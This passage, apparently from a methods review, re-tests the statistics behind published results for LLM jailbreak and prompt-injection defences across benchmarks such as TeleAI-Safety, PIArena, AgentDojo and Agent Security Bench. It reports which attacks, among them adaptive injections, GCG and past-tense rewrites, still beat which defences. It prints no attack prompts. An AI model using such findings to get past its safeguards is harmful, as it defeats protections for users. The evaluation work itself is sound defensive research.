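Settings that a developer treats as fixed also tend to change. On the task-tampering benchmark, DRIFT-iso had a lower ASR than Sandwich with Claude Sonnet 4, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who chose DRIFT-iso for its lower ASR and then upgraded to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have lost that advantage, and would have noticed only by running the comparison again.

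## How many published gains survive testing

Papers that introduce benchmarks for language models seldom use statistics to check whether scores differ. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure is approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (average kappa of 0.52 across all the review's questions).

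This is indirect evidence about defences. A missing significance test does more harm in a defence paper than in a benchmark paper, because a defence paper usually claims that one method beats another, while a benchmark paper mainly introduces a test. But most defence papers publish attack success rates (ASRs), and many also give the number of cases. With both, a reader can run an unpaired test.

### Twenty-nine jailbreak defences

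*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 jailbreak defences against 19 attacks on Vicuna 7B and published all 551 attack success rates without confidence intervals. If each rate covers all 342 harmful requests in the benchmark, two rates near 50% must differ by at least about 7.5 points for the difference to be significant.

The table covers five of the attacks. The third column shows how many defences have an ASR significantly below the undefended rate, and the fourth how many still do after a Bonferroni correction for 551 tests.

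| Attack | ASR without defence | Significant, of 29 | Significant after correction, of 29 | Two lowest ASRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFUZZER | 72% | 29 | 29 | Aligner 4%, Self-Defense 7% |
| PAIR | 74% | 29 | 28 | Prompt Guard 1%, RA-LLM 3% |
| LAA | 72% | 24 | 15 | Backdoor Alignment 19%, SmoothLLM 20% |
| Past tense | 54% | 21 | 4 | RA-LLM 35%, PPL 36% |
| Jailbroken | 12% | 20 | 13 | Five defences at 1% |

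Across all 19 attacks, 480 of the 551 attack success rates (87%) are significantly lower than without a defence, and 387 (70%) remain so after the correction. Most of these defences therefore make most of these attacks succeed less often. The main exception is the past-tense attack, which rewrites a request as a question about the past.

The data provide much less evidence about which defence is best. The leading defence is significantly ahead of the runner-up for only 3 of the 19 attacks. Chen and colleagues single out two defences as especially strong: RA-LLM, which removes parts of the prompt and checks the result, and ICD, which shows the model examples of safe answers. RA-LLM has the lower average ASR (12.7% against 14.8%), but ICD has the lower ASR on eight attacks and RA-LLM on seven, with four ties, so their order depends on the mix of attacks.

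Chen and colleagues also say that paraphrasing has limited effectiveness as a defence. Its average ASR is 27.5%, the same as the perplexity filter PPL's, and eight other defences have higher averages.

Differences between judges make even the comparison with no defence less certain. The undefended attack success rates (ASRs) match the average across 19 judges, whose ASRs for PAIR ranged from 2% to 98%. If a single judge scored the defended runs, part of every gap between defended and undefended ASRs comes from the change of judge.

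Also, none of the 551 defended ASRs is higher than the undefended one. Several defences appear to have no effect against a particular attack, and if the runs were independent, chance would push some of their ASRs above the undefended rate. The runs may share prompts or outputs, or the scoring may differ. In either case, an unpaired test describes the data poorly.

Readers also have to rely on the tables instead of the discussion. The text gives the attack success rate (ASR) of an attack called Morpheus against perplexity filters as 33%, but the table lists it as 55%.

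### Eight injection defences

Geng and colleagues report that four of the 13 datasets in PIArena, their prompt-injection benchmark, have 200 cases each and the other nine have 100 each. Their default attack simply inserts the attacker's request into a document. Each of eight defences is compared with no defence on every dataset, and the last column applies a Bonferroni correction for these 104 comparisons.

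| Defence | Utility without attack | Average ASR | Datasets with a significant reduction, of 13 | After correction, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 56% | | |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 13 | 12 |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 4% | 13 | 12 |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 11% | 11 | 10 |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 26% | 11 | 8 |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% | 8 | 7 |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 30% | 8 | 6 |
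| DataFilter | 63% | 37% | 9 | 4 |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 50% | 4 | 3 |

In total, 77 of the 104 reductions (74%) are significant, and 62 (60%) are after the correction.

Some of the failures reflect the dataset more than the defence. On Qasper, a set of questions about long research papers, the attack succeeded in only 10 of 100 cases without a defence. Attention Tracker stopped all ten and its result still does not pass the correction, so no defence could have passed on that dataset.

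PISanitizer has the clearest practical advantage. Of the three defences that kept at least 70% utility, it had the lowest attack success rate, at 11%, compared with 27% for PIGuard and 50% for PromptArmor. With 1,700 cases, those gaps are too large to be explained by chance.

But the advantage holds only for this attack. Geng and colleagues also used an attack that rewrites the injected text in response to the defence. It succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, 92% with PromptArmor and 86% with PISanitizer. Both reductions are highly statistically significant, but the attack still succeeds too often for either defence to be much use.

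Another test used the GCG attack on 100 news-summary cases. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 63% with no defence to 86% with SecAlign++. The increase remains statistically significant after correcting for the testing of eight defences (p = 0.0002), although SecAlign++ had the second-lowest ASR against the default attack.

Some figures in the discussion are wrong, as in Chen and colleagues' paper. The discussion gives DataFilter's ASRs on two attacks as 52% and 51%, but those are its utility figures. The table lists the ASRs as 22% and 37%.

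### Scoring flaws in AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench

A gain can pass every significance test even when the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found examples of this while testing their own defence, the Sanitizer, a language model that removes suspicious instructions from each tool result before the agent reads it. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Sanitizer lowered the attack success rate from 57.7% to 0%.

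They describe two flaws in how AgentDojo measures utility under attack:

- Some injections overwrite information that the task needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill. The agent then fails the task even if it ignores the attacker.
- Some checks are too rigid. One task asks the agent to send a summary to a user, and the check requires that user's inbox to contain exactly one new message. An agent that sends the right summary and one other message fails.

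Fixing these flaws raised the utility of an undefended GPT-4o agent under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. The flaws do not directly change ASR, but they distort claims that a defence preserves utility under attack.

The flaw in Agent Security Bench is worse because it affects the attack success rate (ASR). The benchmark adds the attacker's tool to the agent's selection even if the agent did not choose it, then counts any use of that tool as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let an undefended agent choose its own tools, ASR fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. On the original benchmark, the Sanitizer's reduction in ASR from 68.8% to 16.3% is significant by any test, but most of the attacks behind that result would not have succeeded if the agent had chosen its own tools. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using the benchmark's figures in future.

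Another problem with their AgentDojo table is that the four older defences compared with the Sanitizer may have faced a different set of cases. The table lists 949 cases for the benchmark, but the ± figures on those defences' rates match 95% margins for about 630. Four more rows, including CaMeL and PromptArmor, come from other papers because the team could not fully reproduce the results.

### Eleven comparisons

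The tables above supply six comparisons: one from Chen and colleagues, three from Geng and colleagues, and two from Bhagwatkar and colleagues. Five more bring the number of papers to eight:

- Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PANDAGUARD*, tested nine jailbreak defences on 49 models, using the same 100 harmful requests throughout.
- Pratap and colleagues tested five defences on six models with 100 single-turn jailbreaks.
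- *Safety Context Injection* lowered the ASR of Qwen3-Thinking on AdvBench, averaged over five families of jailbreak.
- Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences on the task-tampering benchmark.
- Pan and colleagues tested five defences against memory poisoning, a close relative of prompt injection, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Comparison | Separate cases | Runs per defence | ASR without defence | ASR with a defence | Reported uncertainty |
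|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleAI-Safety | 342 | 6,498 | 51% | 13% to 38% | None |
| PandaGuard | 100 | 102,900 | 12% | 4% to 12% | None |
| Single-turn jailbreaks | 100 | About 600 | 13.3% | 10.7% to 16.0% | Some intervals and tests |
| Safety Context Injection | At least 100 per family | At least 500 | 89% | 25% | t-tests over families |
| PIArena, direct attack | 1,700 | 1,700 | 56% | 0% to 50% | None |
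| PIArena, false claims | 100 | 100 | 81% | 1% to 82% | None |
| PIArena, GCG | 100 | 100 | 63% | 0% to 86% | None |
| AgentDojo | 949 | 949 | 57.7% | 0% to 41.7% | ± for each rate |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | 400 | 68.8% | 16.3% to 71.2% | ± for each rate |
| Task tampering | 90 | 7,165 | 17.0% | 1.3% to 15.6% | Case bootstrap |
| Memory poisoning | 1,016 | About 1,000 | 58.8% | 50.6% to 58.8% | Case bootstrap |

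The run counts for TeleAI-Safety and PandaGuard assume that every attack used every request. The AgentDojo row leaves out the results from other papers.

These tables support three kinds of claim. The first is that a defence has a lower ASR than no defence. The second is that the leading defence beats the next best. In a paper that proposes a defence, this usually means that the new defence beats the best earlier one. The third is that the complete ranking is correct.

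The tables contain 91 comparisons between a defence and no defence. The defence has a lower ASR in 83 of them, a higher one in six and the same one in two. The 83 reductions are the published gains to test, in three steps:

1. Divide each difference in ASR by its unpaired standard error. The result, z, must exceed 1.96.
2. Apply Holm's correction within each table, counting every defence in it.
3. Repeat step 2 with the variance multiplied by a design effect of 5 and then 20, which means dividing z by √5 or √20.

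The design effects are assumptions. Only Zhang and colleagues' data allow us to estimate a design effect, which is about 20. A design effect of 1 gives the same result as step 2.

| Comparison | Gains | Unpaired test | Holm's correction (design effect 1) | Design effect 5 | Design effect 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleAI-Safety | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| PandaGuard | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Single-turn jailbreaks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
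| Safety Context Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PIArena, direct attack | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| PIArena, false claims | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| PIArena, GCG | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| AgentDojo | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent Security Bench | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Task tampering | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Memory poisoning | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **83** | **73 (88%)** | **71 (86%)** | **64 (77%)** | **56 (67%)** |

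Most of the gains over no defence survive, even with a design effect of 20, but TeleAI-Safety has a large influence on the total. Without it, 44 of 54 gains (81%) pass the unpaired test, 42 (78%) pass the correction, 35 (65%) pass with a design effect of 5, and 27 (50%) pass with a design effect of 20.

The correction removes only two gains. Most reductions are either so large that they survive any reasonable correction or too small to pass even without one. Clustering makes a much bigger difference, but papers report it less often than they report the number of defences.

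### Choosing a design effect

The design effects assumed in the columns fit some tables better than others. If cases are unrelated, the design effect cannot exceed the number of runs per case. PIArena runs each defence once per case for a given attack, so the design effect is 1 unless the cases resemble each other. The zeros in the last column for two PIArena tables are therefore too pessimistic. TeleAI-Safety has 19 runs per request, so its design effect is at most 19 if requests are unrelated, and all 29 gains pass even at 20.

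For PandaGuard, 20 is probably too low. Shen and colleagues used 49 models and 21 attack conditions, including the plain request, so each defence has 1,029 runs per request. If the correlation between runs on the same request were 0.24, as in the task-tampering data, the design effect would be

1 + 1,028 × 0.24 ≈ 248

The 102,900 runs would then give about as much information as 415 independent ones, and only five of the nine gains would pass. Those for SmoothLLM, in-context learning, RPO and the perplexity filter would fail. Shen and colleagues say that all the defences lowered ASR, but their published figures for the 49 models average 11.9% with the perplexity filter and 12.0% with no defence.

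Zhang and colleagues' data also allow the unpaired test to be checked against a better method, their paired case bootstrap. In the bootstrap, every defence except Progent lowered ASR. The unpaired test with a design effect of 1 passes all seven defences, wrongly including Progent. With a design effect of 20, it passes five and wrongly excludes Spotlighting. Some of the 27 gains that fail in the last column are probably real but small.

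### Leads and rankings

Ten of the eleven tables compare at least two defences and so have a leader. In six of the ten, the leader's ASR is significantly lower than the runner-up's by an unpaired test. The difference remains significant in five after correcting for every possible pair of defences, which is appropriate because the leader was identified from the same data. It is still significant in five tables with a design effect of 5, but in only two with a design effect of 20.

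These five leads are less useful than they look:

| Table | Leader | Runner-up | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGuard | Paraphrase, 3.8% | Semantic SmoothLLM, 4.8% | The lead fails with a design effect of 20. |
| PIArena, direct attack | Attention Tracker, 0% | SecAlign++, 4% | The leader keeps 15% utility. |
| PIArena, false claims | Attention Tracker, 1% | DataSentinel, 44% | The leader keeps 0% utility on this dataset. |
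| Agent Security Bench | Sanitizer, 16.3% | Instructional prevention, 59.3% | The benchmark adds the attacker's tool itself. |
| Task tampering | CaMeL, 1.3% | DRIFT-iso, 6.6% | The leader keeps 13.3% utility. |

In three of the five, the leading defence wins by making the system nearly useless. Only the Sanitizer's and CaMeL's leads, in the last two rows, remain after every step.

On AgentDojo, the Sanitizer cannot beat the best earlier defence on ASR, because both it and CaMeL have a published ASR of 0%. The Sanitizer does have higher utility without an attack, at 74.1% against CaMeL's 53.6%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues then found a difference in ASR between two defences when they ran stronger attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, including some adapted to the defence. These attacks succeeded 30.0% of the time against the Sanitizer and 75.5% against PromptArmor.

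None of the ten complete rankings passes, even without a correction, because every table has at least one pair of neighbouring defences that an unpaired test cannot separate. In TeleAI-Safety, the test separates 7 of the 28 neighbouring pairs. The third and fourth defences, for example, have average ASRs of 16.4% and 16.5%.

### What the totals reveal about a paired test

The defences in most of these tables faced the same cases, so a paired test would be more appropriate. The authors rarely publish the outcomes that it needs, but the totals limit how far the failures can overlap, as they did for defences G and H. There, the exact test could not find a significant difference at any overlap. With 12 and 5 successes in 100 cases, the verdict depends on the overlap:

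| Cases broken under both | Only under the first | Only under the second | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 5 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 11 | 4 | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 0.092 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 0.065 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

The exact p-value can be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.14, depending on how many failures the two defences share, so the published rates are not enough to tell whether the difference is significant. If the defences failed independently, they would share 0.6 failures on average. Cases that are easy to attack under both would raise the overlap and lower the p-value, but the totals do not show by how much.

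When the results of two defences overlap as much as possible, every disagreement favours the same defence, so the number of disagreements equals the gap between the two totals. The exact test requires at least six such disagreements for significance and the mid-p test requires five, so a smaller gap can never be significant, whatever the size of the benchmark.

Ten of the 83 gains failed the unpaired test. Four of them have gaps of about three cases or fewer, which is too small to pass even a paired test. These four are Erase-and-Check in Pratap and colleagues' data (80 successes against 79), DataFilter against false claims, PromptArmor against GCG, and memory sanitization. The other six might pass a paired test if the successes with and without the defence overlap enough.

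In Pratap and colleagues' tests on the model Granite, SmoothLLM lowered the number of successful jailbreaks from 56 to 49 in 100. The paper reports p ≈ 0.32 from an unpaired test and calls the improvement non-significant. These totals leave the comparison undecided, because an exact paired test could give a p-value anywhere from 0.016 to about 0.54, depending on how many jailbreaks worked both with and without SmoothLLM. At least five must have done so, since 56 and 49 add up to 105. The team released its records, so anyone can calculate the paired p-value.

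A paired test can be run from the totals alone when no jailbreaks succeed either with or without the defence, because none can then have succeeded in both conditions. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 jailbreaks without a defence, but 11 succeeded with Erase-and-Check. All 11 changes were therefore from refusal to success, which gives an exact p-value of 0.001. This remains significant after correcting for all 30 combinations of model and defence in the study, so the defence appears to have made this model less safe.

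The only improvement in those 30 combinations that clearly passes the same correction is Self-Denoised Smoothing on Granite, where ASR fell from 56% to 28%. Averaging over six models hides this improvement, because four of them already refused every jailbreak and their ASR could not fall further. On a fifth model, Phi-4, the same defence raised ASR from 24% to 36%.

### Comparing models

The same problems affect comparisons between undefended models. Geng and colleagues ran their default attack on ten models, using the 200 cases from SQuAD. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ASR, at 31%. The next lowest was 61%, for gpt-oss-120b, and that gap is far too large to be due to chance.

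Of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking, only the one between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the next model is significant in an unpaired test. The gaps between GPT-5 (70% ASR) and GPT-4o-mini (76%), and between Gemini 3 Pro (83%) and Gemini 3 Flash (88%), are not. The claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the attack best is therefore well supported, but the order of the other nine models is mostly unsettled.

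Separating stronger models takes more cases because their rates are lower and the gaps are smaller. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. An unpaired test would need about 1,600 independent scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from another model with a true rate of 7%, or about 8,000 with a design effect of 5. If a developer publishes two such rates without the number of scenarios, readers can't tell whether the models differ.

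### Why the shares do not describe the literature

The eleven tables are a convenience sample. They come only from papers with readable rates and enough information to estimate the number of cases, which excludes the papers with the weakest reporting. A confidence interval around the 86% that pass Holm's correction would be meaningless, because the tables are not a random sample of defence papers.

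Most of the tables in the sample also come from an unusual kind of paper, in which researchers tested other people's defences on a new benchmark and had little reason to favour any of them. Researchers who propose a defence choose the attacks, models and baselines themselves, and may have tried several versions before publishing one. Only two of the eight papers, *Safety Context Injection* and Bhagwatkar and colleagues' study, mainly propose a defence. The shares might be lower in such papers because the evidence is weaker, or higher because researchers mainly publish their clearest successes.

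The 83 gains are also not independent of one another. TeleAI-Safety accounts for 29 of them, all on one model, and the three PIArena tables account for another 21, all from the same eight defences. Several methods, including SmoothLLM, Spotlighting and paraphrasing, appear in more than one table. A different choice of eleven tables could easily change the totals by ten points or more.
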